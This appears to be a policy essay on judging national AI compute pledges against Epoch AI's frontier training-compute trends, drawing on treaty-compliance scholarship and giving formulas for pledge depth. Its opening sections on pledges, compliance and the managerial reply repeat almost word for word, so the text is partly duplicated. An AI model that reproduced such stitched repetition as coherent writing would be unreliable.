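# Frontier training compute trends as a baseline for judging national AI pledges

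## Pledges, baselines and the test for an empty promise

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3 (released in 2020) and about $2 \times 10^{25}$ to train GPT-4 (released in 2023). By these estimates, GPT-4 took a little under two orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3.

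Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Compute at and near that frontier has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to stop very large training runs, describes total compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. For this reason, people who draft international rules for AI often write them in terms of FLOP.

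A government's pledge changes something only if the country would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what the country would have done, so a baseline (also called business as usual) is used to estimate it. The worldwide growth of frontier training compute is an obvious candidate because it is public and fairly steady, and no single government drew it up. But it is much less clear that this global trend can show what one particular country would have done.

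A government can make a ceiling pledge, which is a promise to stay below a stated level of training compute, or an expansion pledge, which is a promise to reach at least a stated level of computing capacity. Expansion pledges usually refer to installed capacity, meaning the computing power of the AI chips in place, regardless of how they are used. Installed capacity is often counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

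Most of the treaty proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews set a threshold for training compute. The review calls such thresholds necessary but imperfect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed compute ceilings from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

These proposals would give every party the same limit. Under a looser alternative, pledge-and-review, each state sets its own commitment and the parties periodically review the results. The Paris Agreement on climate change works this way, and several writers want to copy it. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes voluntary national commitments with peer accountability. In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, calls for evolving commitments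 and a mechanism for assessing their credibility and impact, but she does not say what the impact would be measured against. A known weakness of the Paris model is that parties must submit national targets but have no legal duty to reach them, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains, and a state that picks its own target can pick an easy one.

### What a good compliance record leaves out

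*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checks whether AI companies kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023. This is a reasonable thing to check, but by a standard argument, now thirty years old, a good score can mean very little.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree with scholars they call the managerial school that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. The managerial school concluded from this that enforcement matters little and that the way to improve cooperation is through clearer rules, technical help and dispute settlement. Downs and colleagues reject that conclusion because states choose which treaties to sign.

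Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that cut nothing. She counts few wrong notes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she hasn't checked how difficult the music was. An orchestra that rehearses less will play easier pieces, so its error count will stay low. Similarly, a state that expects trouble keeping a demanding treaty will negotiate an undemanding one and comply with it.

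To control for how demanding a treaty is, Downs and colleagues introduce depth, which they define as the distance between what a treaty requires and what the states would have done without it. What a treaty actually achieves may differ from what it requires, but they use the requirement because people judge compliance against it. They also considered defining depth as the share of all possible gains from cooperation that a treaty captures, but nobody can say what the ideal treaty would achieve.

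Several famous agreements look shallow by this standard. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. SALT II let each side's nuclear arsenal grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides were already planning. Downs and colleagues also cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

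The opposite case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues report that arms-control scholars regard it as both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most violations. The Japanese battleship Yamato weighed 95 percent more than its announced figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban AI training above set thresholds, cites the naval treaty as a precedent for limits below the current maximum. The naval treaty is a good precedent for depth, but a compliance score alone would rank it below SALT, which seems backwards.

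A small model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent underlies the cases. As the mutual cut deepens, each side's gain from cheating grows faster than its gain from cooperating. In a numerical example, a 5 percent cut is sustainable if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. So when states have little power to punish each other, the treaties that last will tend to be shallow, and compliance will look excellent. A pledge-and-review agreement on AI would have very little enforcement, so if the model carries over, we should expect near-perfect compliance whether or not the agreement accomplishes anything.

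### The managerial reply

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out the position that Downs and colleagues attacked three years later, but it already contains an answer to them. Chayes and Chayes hold that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They therefore treat two claims, that states mostly keep their word and that states break it whenever it suits them, as background assumptions, and choose the first because it is more useful to people who have to write and run treaties. They argue that reassessing every week whether compliance is worthwhile takes a lot of effort, and that bureaucracies follow rules by default. Where states do fall short, they think the cause is usually vague wording, lack of capacity, or the time that large economic changes take, and rarely deliberate cheating.

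Chayes and Chayes also recognize that states can comply with a treaty without solving the problem it addresses. The members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes still treat compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness, since governments normally write treaties to lessen the problem at hand. Downs and colleagues do not accept that inference.

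Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* that parties preparing and negotiating a treaty "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". Before the 1985 ozone convention, the American position had to pass through about ten agencies. If a process like that changes what a government wants, the government may already be doing what the treaty will require by the day it signs. A baseline drawn on that day would show zero depth, even though the talks had changed the country's conduct a great deal.

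Downs and colleagues note that most of the emissions cuts under the Montreal Protocol came before ratification, and they read this as a sign that the agreement was shallow. A managerialist could read the same dates as a sign that the negotiations worked, and the timing alone doesn't settle which reading is right. The managerial argument therefore implies that anyone measuring a pledge has to start before the negotiations do, which I think rules out some baselines but not others. Downs and colleagues also anticipate the reply that trade and the environment differ from security, and they answer that enforcement tightened along with depth in trade too.

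## Pledges, baselines and the test for an empty promise

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about $2 \times 10^{25}$ to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The difference is a little under two orders of magnitude.

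Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Training compute at and near that frontier has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to stop very large training runs, describes total compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. For this reason, people drafting international rules for AI often write them in terms of FLOP.

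A government's pledge changes something only if the country would have acted differently without it. A baseline (also called business as usual) is an estimate of what the country would have done without the pledge, which nobody can observe. The worldwide growth of frontier training compute is an obvious candidate, since it is public and fairly steady and no single government drew it up. It is much less clear whether a global trend is a good estimate of what one particular country would have done.

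A government makes a ceiling pledge when it promises to stay below a stated level of training compute, and an expansion pledge when it promises to reach at least a stated level of computing capacity. Expansion pledges usually refer to installed capacity, which is the computing power of the AI chips in place, regardless of whether or how their owners use them. This is often expressed in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

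Most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) set a threshold for training compute, though the review calls such thresholds necessary but imperfect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list proposed ceilings from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

A treaty of that kind gives its parties a common limit. The looser alternative is pledge-and-review, in which each state sets its own commitment and the parties periodically review the results. The Paris Agreement on climate change works this way, and several writers want to copy it for AI. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes voluntary national commitments with peer accountability. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio calls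 for evolving commitments and a way to assess their credibility and impact, but she doesn't say what baseline to measure the impact against. Pledge-and-review has a known weakness in climate policy. As Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains, the Paris parties must submit national targets but have no legal duty to reach them, and because each state sets its own target, it can choose one that is easy to meet.

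### What a good compliance record leaves out

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checks whether AI companies kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023. This is a reasonable question, but a good score can mean very little, and the standard argument for why is thirty years old.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) respond to scholars they call the managerial school. These scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little and that better cooperation will come from clearer rules, technical help and dispute settlement. Downs and colleagues accept the observation but reject the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign.

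Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that cut nothing. She counts few wrong notes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she hasn't checked the programme, and an orchestra that barely rehearses will play easier pieces, which keeps its error count low. Likewise, a state that expects trouble keeping a demanding treaty will negotiate an undemanding one and comply with it.

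To control for how demanding a treaty is, Downs and colleagues introduce a measure called depth. They define it as the difference between what a treaty requires and what the states would have done without it. They first considered using the share of all possible gains from cooperation that a treaty captures, but it is hard to say what an ideal treaty would achieve. What a treaty actually achieves may differ from what it requires, but they use the requirement because people judge compliance against it.

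Several famous agreements look shallow by this standard. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States had none under construction at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. SALT II let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, in line with what both sides already planned. Downs and colleagues also cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

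The opposite case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues report that arms-control scholars regard it as both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese battleship Yamato weighed 95 percent more than its announced figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban AI training above set thresholds, cites the naval treaty as a precedent for limits below the current maximum. It is a good precedent for depth, so it seems wrong to rank it below SALT, as a compliance score alone would.

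A small model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent underlies the cases. As the mutual cut deepens, each side's gain from cheating grows faster than its gain from cooperating. In the model's numerical example, a 5 percent cut survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. So where states have little power to punish each other, the treaties that last will tend to be shallow, and the compliance record will look excellent. A pledge-and-review agreement on AI would have very little enforcement. If the model carries over, we should expect near-perfect compliance whether or not the agreement accomplishes anything.

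### The managerial reply

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) appeared three years before Downs and colleagues attacked its position, but it contains an answer to them. Chayes and Chayes hold that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They treat both the claim that states mostly keep their word and the claim that states break it whenever it suits them as background assumptions, and they choose the first because it is more useful to people who have to write and run treaties. They also argue that constantly recalculating costs and benefits takes resources, and that bureaucracies follow rules by default. They attribute most shortfalls to vague wording, lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take, and they think deliberate cheating is rare.

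Chayes and Chayes also know that states can comply with a treaty without achieving its aim. The members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes still think compliance may be a fair first approximation of effectiveness, since governments ordinarily write treaties to reduce the problem at hand. Downs and colleagues do not accept that approximation.

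In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes argue that parties negotiating a treaty "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". Before the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, the American position had to pass through about ten separate agencies and offices. If a process like that changes what a government wants, the government may already be doing what the treaty will require by the day it signs. A baseline from that day would show zero depth, even though the talks had changed the country's policy a great deal.

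In the case of the Montreal Protocol, Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and they read this as a sign of shallowness. A managerialist could read the same dates as a sign that the negotiations worked. The timing alone doesn't settle which reading is right, but the managerial argument does establish that the baseline for measuring a pledge should date from before the negotiations, not merely from before the signature.

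### Turning the argument into a test

For compute the natural scale is logarithmic, because the quantity grows by multiplication. Write $B(T)$ for the baseline at the pledge's target date $T$, and $C$ for the ceiling. The depth of a ceiling pledge is then

$$D = \log_{10} B(T) - \log_{10} C$$

and for an expansion pledge with target $E$ the sign reverses:

$$D = \log_{10} E - \log_{10} B(T)$$

Depth is measured in orders of magnitude. If it is zero or negative, the pledge requires nothing beyond the baseline and is empty.

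Suppose a country's baseline for 2030 is a largest training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP. A ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP has a depth of 1, because it limits the country to a tenth of the compute it would have used. A ceiling of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP has a depth of about −0.5 and is empty, because it is above the baseline.

Depth also converts into time. At four- to fivefold growth a year, one order of magnitude takes between 17 and 20 months (own calculation), so a ceiling with a depth of 1 keeps a country at roughly the level its baseline reached a year and a half earlier. A fixed ceiling gets deeper as the target date moves out. If the trend holds, a limit of ten times today's largest run begins to bind only after about a year and a half. An expansion pledge instead loses depth as the baseline grows. Depth is therefore meaningful only when it is given for a specific date.

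The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the formula. When no trustworthy theoretical estimate exists, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the status quo at signature or an extrapolation of the earlier year-to-year change, though they call both crude. The two baselines may not differ much for tariffs, but they differ greatly for compute. A hypothetical promise that in two years no training run will exceed double today's largest has a depth of −0.3 against the status quo, which makes it an empty pledge. Its depth is between 0.9 and 1.1 against a trend of four- to fivefold growth a year, which makes it a very demanding one (own calculation).

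A trend is uncertain, though, so $B(T)$ is a spread of possible values and not a single number. The useful output is then the probability that the pledge binds, which for a ceiling means the probability that the baseline lies above it. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, with median $m$ and standard deviation $s$, this is

$$P(\text{binds}) = P\big(\log_{10} B(T) > \log_{10} C\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \log_{10} C}{s}\right)$$

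where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is just the central estimate of depth, so what counts is depth relative to uncertainty. ("Binds" has the economist's meaning: the limit forces a change of behaviour. A purely voluntary pledge can bind in this sense, and a ratified treaty can fail to.)

A test of a pledge about actual training runs needs to take $s$ from a prediction band, which covers where a future model will fall, including scatter around the trend and errors in the data. A parameter band is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty about the trend's average growth rate, and someone who uses it will declare far too many pledges settled. A hindcast shows how wide the prediction band should be by applying the forecasting method to past data and comparing the result with what happened.

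If $s$ is 0.5, again an invented figure, the ceiling at $10^{26}$ FLOP binds with a probability of about 98 percent. The one at $3 \times 10^{27}$, which looked plainly empty earlier, still has a 17 percent chance of binding. If a pledge counts as binding at 90 percent or more and empty at 10 percent or less (any such cut-offs are a convention), the status of that second ceiling is undetermined. With these numbers, the same is true of every ceiling from about a quarter of the median baseline to a little over four times it, or around a year of growth in each direction.

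A verdict of "undetermined" means that the evidence can't show whether the country would have crossed its ceiling without the pledge. It doesn't mean that the pledge is moderately demanding. Waiting for the target date helps less than one might hope, because even then no one can observe what the country would have done without the pledge. A country that ends up above its ceiling has shown that it would have crossed it anyway, and one that ends up just under was probably held back by it. But a country that finishes far below may never have wanted to go higher, or may have cut back more than it promised, and the compute figures would look the same in both cases.

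A government that wants its pledge to look ambitious but require little extra effort will set it close to what it privately expects to do anyway. If many governments do this, pledges will cluster around the baseline, where the test is least able to distinguish empty pledges from binding ones. For this reason alone, we should expect the verdict on a fair number of pledges to be undetermined.

### What the baseline has to satisfy

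A trend line is a valid baseline only if it predates the pledge, is outside the pledging state's influence, excludes the pledge's effects, and uses the same unit as the pledge.

The baseline needs to be fixed in advance because anyone free to choose it afterwards can reach either verdict, as in the doubling example, where a change of baseline turned an empty promise into a demanding one. But a baseline fixed in advance can become outdated. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40, which is deep by any earlier trend. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it as deep because that trend came from a Soviet political system that no longer existed. A country that lost its supply of advanced chips shortly after making an AI pledge would raise the same problem. A partial remedy is to fix a rule for calculating the baseline in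 advance, including which later data may update it.

A government can influence the simplest estimate, which is the country's own past growth. If it sees a ceiling coming, it can encourage a burst of large training runs first and so raise the line against which others will measure its restraint. A worldwide trend is much harder to influence, though not equally hard for every country. In Epoch AI's data of May 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI accounted for two of the three largest models, and all three companies are American or American-owned. The worldwide trend is therefore to a considerable extent a record of the United States' own behaviour. A country with no frontier developer has no such effect on the trend, but for the same reason the trend may be irrelevant to it.

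It is hard to keep the pledge's own effects out of the baseline. Data from after the pledge contain them, and data from the negotiating period may too, if Chayes and Chayes are right about how interests change. Effects can also cross borders. When one large country caps its training runs, developers elsewhere may slow down because they face less competition, or may take over work that has moved to them. Either way, the pledge shifts the worldwide series used to judge it.

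Many comparisons are invalid because their units don't match. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, while installed capacity is the number of operations per second that a set of chips can perform. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would let someone own five H100 chips. Running at full speed for about two years, those chips would perform as many operations as were used to train GPT-3 (own calculation). A hardware cap therefore limits training compute only if it is combined with a time limit. Pledges in megawatts or money are even further removed from training compute. The baseline must also use the same attribution rule as the pledge, which determines whether a training run counts towards the country of the developer's headquarters,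 the data centre, the chips' owner or the chips' user.

### Related work

A brief search found no published proposal to judge states' AI pledges by compute trends, though one may exist. In related work, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how many of a catalogue of known AI techniques developers could still have discovered under a given compute cap. It concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The paper covers the effects of a binding cap but does not address whether a given country's cap binds.

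The closest existing work is probably Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, which uses compute growth to work out how long a pause between two rival powers can last. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, even while both sides honour the pause. Because the chips accumulate without being used for frontier training, a side that secretly resumed would reach the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause had lasted. In the illustrative example, the trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs at month 18.9. The model uses the growth rate to predict when cooperation will fail, but it doesn't measure how far either country has departed from what it would otherwise have done. It is still a reminder that installed compute can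 follow its own baseline when only training is capped.

Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold growth a year as a baseline for expectations about future training compute, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. That baseline is a starting point for a forecast, and a forecaster who learned that a large country had capped its training runs would rightly lower the forecast. Someone judging the cap has to keep the baseline from before the cap. Epoch AI's frontier figure also describes the ten largest models in the world, and in a given year there may be none from the country that made the pledge.

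## How fast frontier training compute has grown worldwide

The growth rate of four- to fivefold a year is the slope of a line fitted to several hundred estimates of training compute. Using it as the baseline $B(T)$ requires knowing where the estimates come from and how much the slope changes when an analyst makes a different but equally reasonable choice.

### How Epoch AI builds the record

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to work it out. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, the preferred method is to count operations. To process one token (a short piece of text), an ordinary language model performs about two operations for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total:

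$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ includes only the active ones.

If the developer discloses its hardware instead, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate, which is the share of peak speed the chips actually reach. In large training runs this is usually only 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI trusts this method less because it usually has to assume the utilisation rate.

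The two methods agree closely for a well-documented model such as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Epoch AI's *Records* uses as an example. Its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens give $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The hardware method, using 1.72 million Nvidia A100 GPU-hours and an assumed 40 percent utilisation, gives $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 8 percent less.

Developers of many closed models disclose too little for either method. For these models, Epoch AI can fit a curve relating benchmark scores to compute, using models whose compute it knows, and estimate a closed model's compute from its scores. This works only if the closed model's developer gets about as much performance from each operation as the other developers do. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a company has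 privately found a much more efficient training method, the estimate will still be too high. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and it labels the estimate speculative.

The choice of models matters as well as the estimates. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has over 5,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to train (or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more), or has comparable historical importance. Epoch AI's staff can also add models at their discretion. The database's main page still lists the old citation threshold of 1,000.

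These rules could make the trend line steeper by raising its recent end, though Epoch AI doesn't estimate by how much. Citations take years to accumulate, so a recent model is more likely to qualify through its cost, and expensive models are mostly those with a lot of compute. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, fair for 2010 to 2018, and sparse before that.

### The main fits

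Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

$$\log_{10} C_i = a + b\,t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$C_i$ is the compute of model $i$, $t_i$ is its publication date in years, and $\varepsilon_i$ is its distance from the line. Compute grows by a factor of $10^b$ each year, so a slope of $b = 0.7$ orders of magnitude a year means fivefold growth.

In its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew 1,000 samples from its list of models, allowing repeats, and refitted the line to each. The 90 percent interval spans the middle 90 percent of the resulting slopes. It therefore describes uncertainty in the slope, not the range in which individual models are likely to fall.

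The table gives the main results. The doubling times are own calculations from the growth factors.

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models, single trend | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models after the break | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
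| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models after the break | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI calls the last interval a 90 percent interval in its text but an 80 percent interval in its summary of results, so it may be somewhat too narrow to read as 90 percent.

Epoch AI attributes the 9.5x growth figure for language models to catch-up. Language models were small in 2017 compared with the largest systems of the day, and they grew quickly until they caught up around the time of GPT-3. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. A forecaster who extrapolated the 9.5x would be treating a one-off catch-up as a permanent growth rate. Forecasters could make the same mistake with a country that starts late and grows quickly.

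Epoch AI also fitted separate trends for three companies. Training compute for the largest models grew by 5.3x a year at OpenAI (2.5–10.2), 4.9x at Google DeepMind (3.8–6.1) and 7.1x at Meta AI (4.8–10.1). The central figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are close to the worldwide one, but the intervals are much wider because a single developer releases few large models. A trend fitted to one country could be uncertain for the same reason.

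Estimates from a short recent period have the same problem. For notable models released after February 2022, growth was 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. This is consistent with the older trend, as Epoch AI says, but it is equally consistent with growth that had slowed to 2x or sped up to 10x, so two years of data can't show that the trend has held.

Later updates give similar numbers. Epoch AI's fit to 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025, gives growth of 4.7x a year (4.3–5.2), although the first sentence on the same page gives 4.4x. Both figures fall inside the interval, but the difference compounds to almost a factor of two over ten years (own calculation). A model's date accounts for 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute (R-squared of 0.60), and the rest is mostly the difference between large and small models released at the same time.

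Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. An Epoch AI overview from September 2026 gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x a year.

### How the start date and the sample move the slope

The most extreme growth estimates come from short periods. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier analyses that reached nearly opposite conclusions. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems released since 2012. In 2021, Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. These doubling times correspond to growth of about 11.5x and less than 1.5x per year (own calculation).

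Sevilla and colleagues could test both claims with data on 123 systems. For September 2012 to December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 2018 result. When they extended the period to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. The 2018 result was therefore roughly right for the years it covered, but compute grew unusually fast in those years.

Training compute doubled every 5.6 months when measured from 2010 and every 5.7 months when measured from 2012. Before 2010, it doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate has therefore changed once already, and the faster rate applies only to the period after 2010.

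Hand-picked samples also give different growth rates. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve representative models and gets 3.5x a year. Its sample runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model trained with about $10^{17}$ FLOP, to the frontier runs of 2026, for which it assumes $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That assumed value is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for the largest model of 2025. A line from the first value to the last would rise nearly fivefold a year (own calculation), so the models in between must largely explain the lower fitted rate. Epoch AI found 10.9x a year (interval 4x to 63x) when it used only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models.

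### What counts as the frontier

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues separated "large-scale" models from the rest. They picked out the unusually large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. To qualify, a model's training compute had to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of its contemporaries on a logarithmic scale. They called this an intuitive decision and found that other reasonable thresholds made little difference. Across the 16 models that qualified between late 2015 and early 2022, training compute doubled every 9.9 months, or grew about 2.3x a year.

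By May 2024 Epoch AI had replaced the threshold with its top-ten rule, which it considers less sensitive to outliers and closer to what people mean by the frontier. In the same data for 2010 to 2024, frontier training compute grew 3.7x a year (3.4–4.0) under the old definition and 5.3x under the new one. The intervals don't overlap because neither includes uncertainty about the definition.

The number of top models included matters far less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, and the slope stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x. This is reassuring because the November 2026 copy of *Records* and the dashboard use the top five, while the database's main page still uses the top ten.

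The change of definition is a practical problem for setting a baseline. In early 2022, the estimated growth rate for the largest models was 2.3x a year. Two years later, it was 4.2x or 5.3x. Over a four-year pledge, the difference between 2.3x and 4.2x a year compounds to a factor of eleven (own calculation). Some of the difference reflects newer data, but much of it comes from how the analysts defined the frontier. A government that fixes its baseline in advance therefore has to fix its definition of the frontier too.

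### The break around 2018

Epoch AI's two growth figures for frontier training compute, 5.3x and 4.2x, come from the same data. The 5.3x figure is the growth rate if a single trend is fitted to the data since 2010. The 4.2x figure comes from a fit that allows the growth rate to change once, and is the rate after that change.

A line with a bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom. To decide whether the improvement is worth the extra complexity, Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

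$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

$\hat{L}$ is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of a model, $k$ is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and $n$ is the number of observations. A lower score is better. Each additional quantity adds $\ln n$ to the score, or about 4.6 points with a hundred observations. A bend is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than this penalty.

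Epoch AI compared four shapes: a straight line, a line with a bend, a line with both a jump and a change of slope, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. For notable models the straight line scored best, though not by enough to rule out the others. The bent line scored better than the straight line in 42 percent of the bootstrap samples. The interval for the bent line's recent slope ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year, because some samples put the bend so close to the end of the data that few models were left to determine the slope.

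The bent line fit the frontier models clearly better than the straight line. With two outliers excluded, its score was 21 points lower (lower is better), and it fit better in every bootstrap sample. The best-fitting date for the bend was January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

A BIC gap of 21 points corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to 1 in favour of the bend by the usual approximation (own calculation). I wouldn't take those odds literally, because the BIC treats observations as independent. A model enters the running top ten only if it is larger than the tenth-largest model before it, so each entry depends on the earlier ones. Epoch AI's other test, cross-validation, gives the bend much weaker support. It fits the line to nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, and adding the bend reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The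 bend is probably real, but including it hardly improves predictions within the period.

The difference between these growth rates matters more for predictions beyond the period studied. After four years, growth of 5.3x a year leads to 2.5 times as much compute as growth of 4.2x (own calculation). That gap of 0.4 orders of magnitude is enough to change the verdict on many pledges.

Epoch AI is unsure what caused the slowdown. It suggests that before 2018 researchers were running experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could grow quickly by using more of it, but that beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Sevilla and colleagues had also considered whether the slower growth they found among large-scale models from 2016 to 2022 was due to the global chip shortage, engineering difficulties, limited budgets, or companies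 training large models without publishing them. If unpublished models were the reason, the slowdown would only reflect gaps in the published data.

The trend for leading language models also bends, around June 2020, but here the growth estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted line. Epoch AI's figure of 5.0x comes from the bent line. A line with a jump has a very slightly better BIC and gives 6.7x (3.5–9.3). Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is also consistent with growth of up to 7x.

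### Two Go-playing systems

Epoch AI excluded the outliers AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual at the time. Including them raises the line around 2017 and makes later growth look slower. The bent line then gives recent growth of only 3.3x a year (2.8–4.1).

Including the two systems lowers the growth estimate to 3.3x only if the analyst allows the trend line to bend but not to jump. With them included, a line with a jump has the best score, 6 points better than the bent line, and it puts recent growth at 4.4x (3.7–5.3).

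The estimates for these systems also seem to have changed. Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017, which implies about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. The list behind Epoch AI's fit to 428 models gives AlphaGo Zero $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 300 times less, so GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero (own calculations). One possible reason is that the newer figure leaves out the simulated games.

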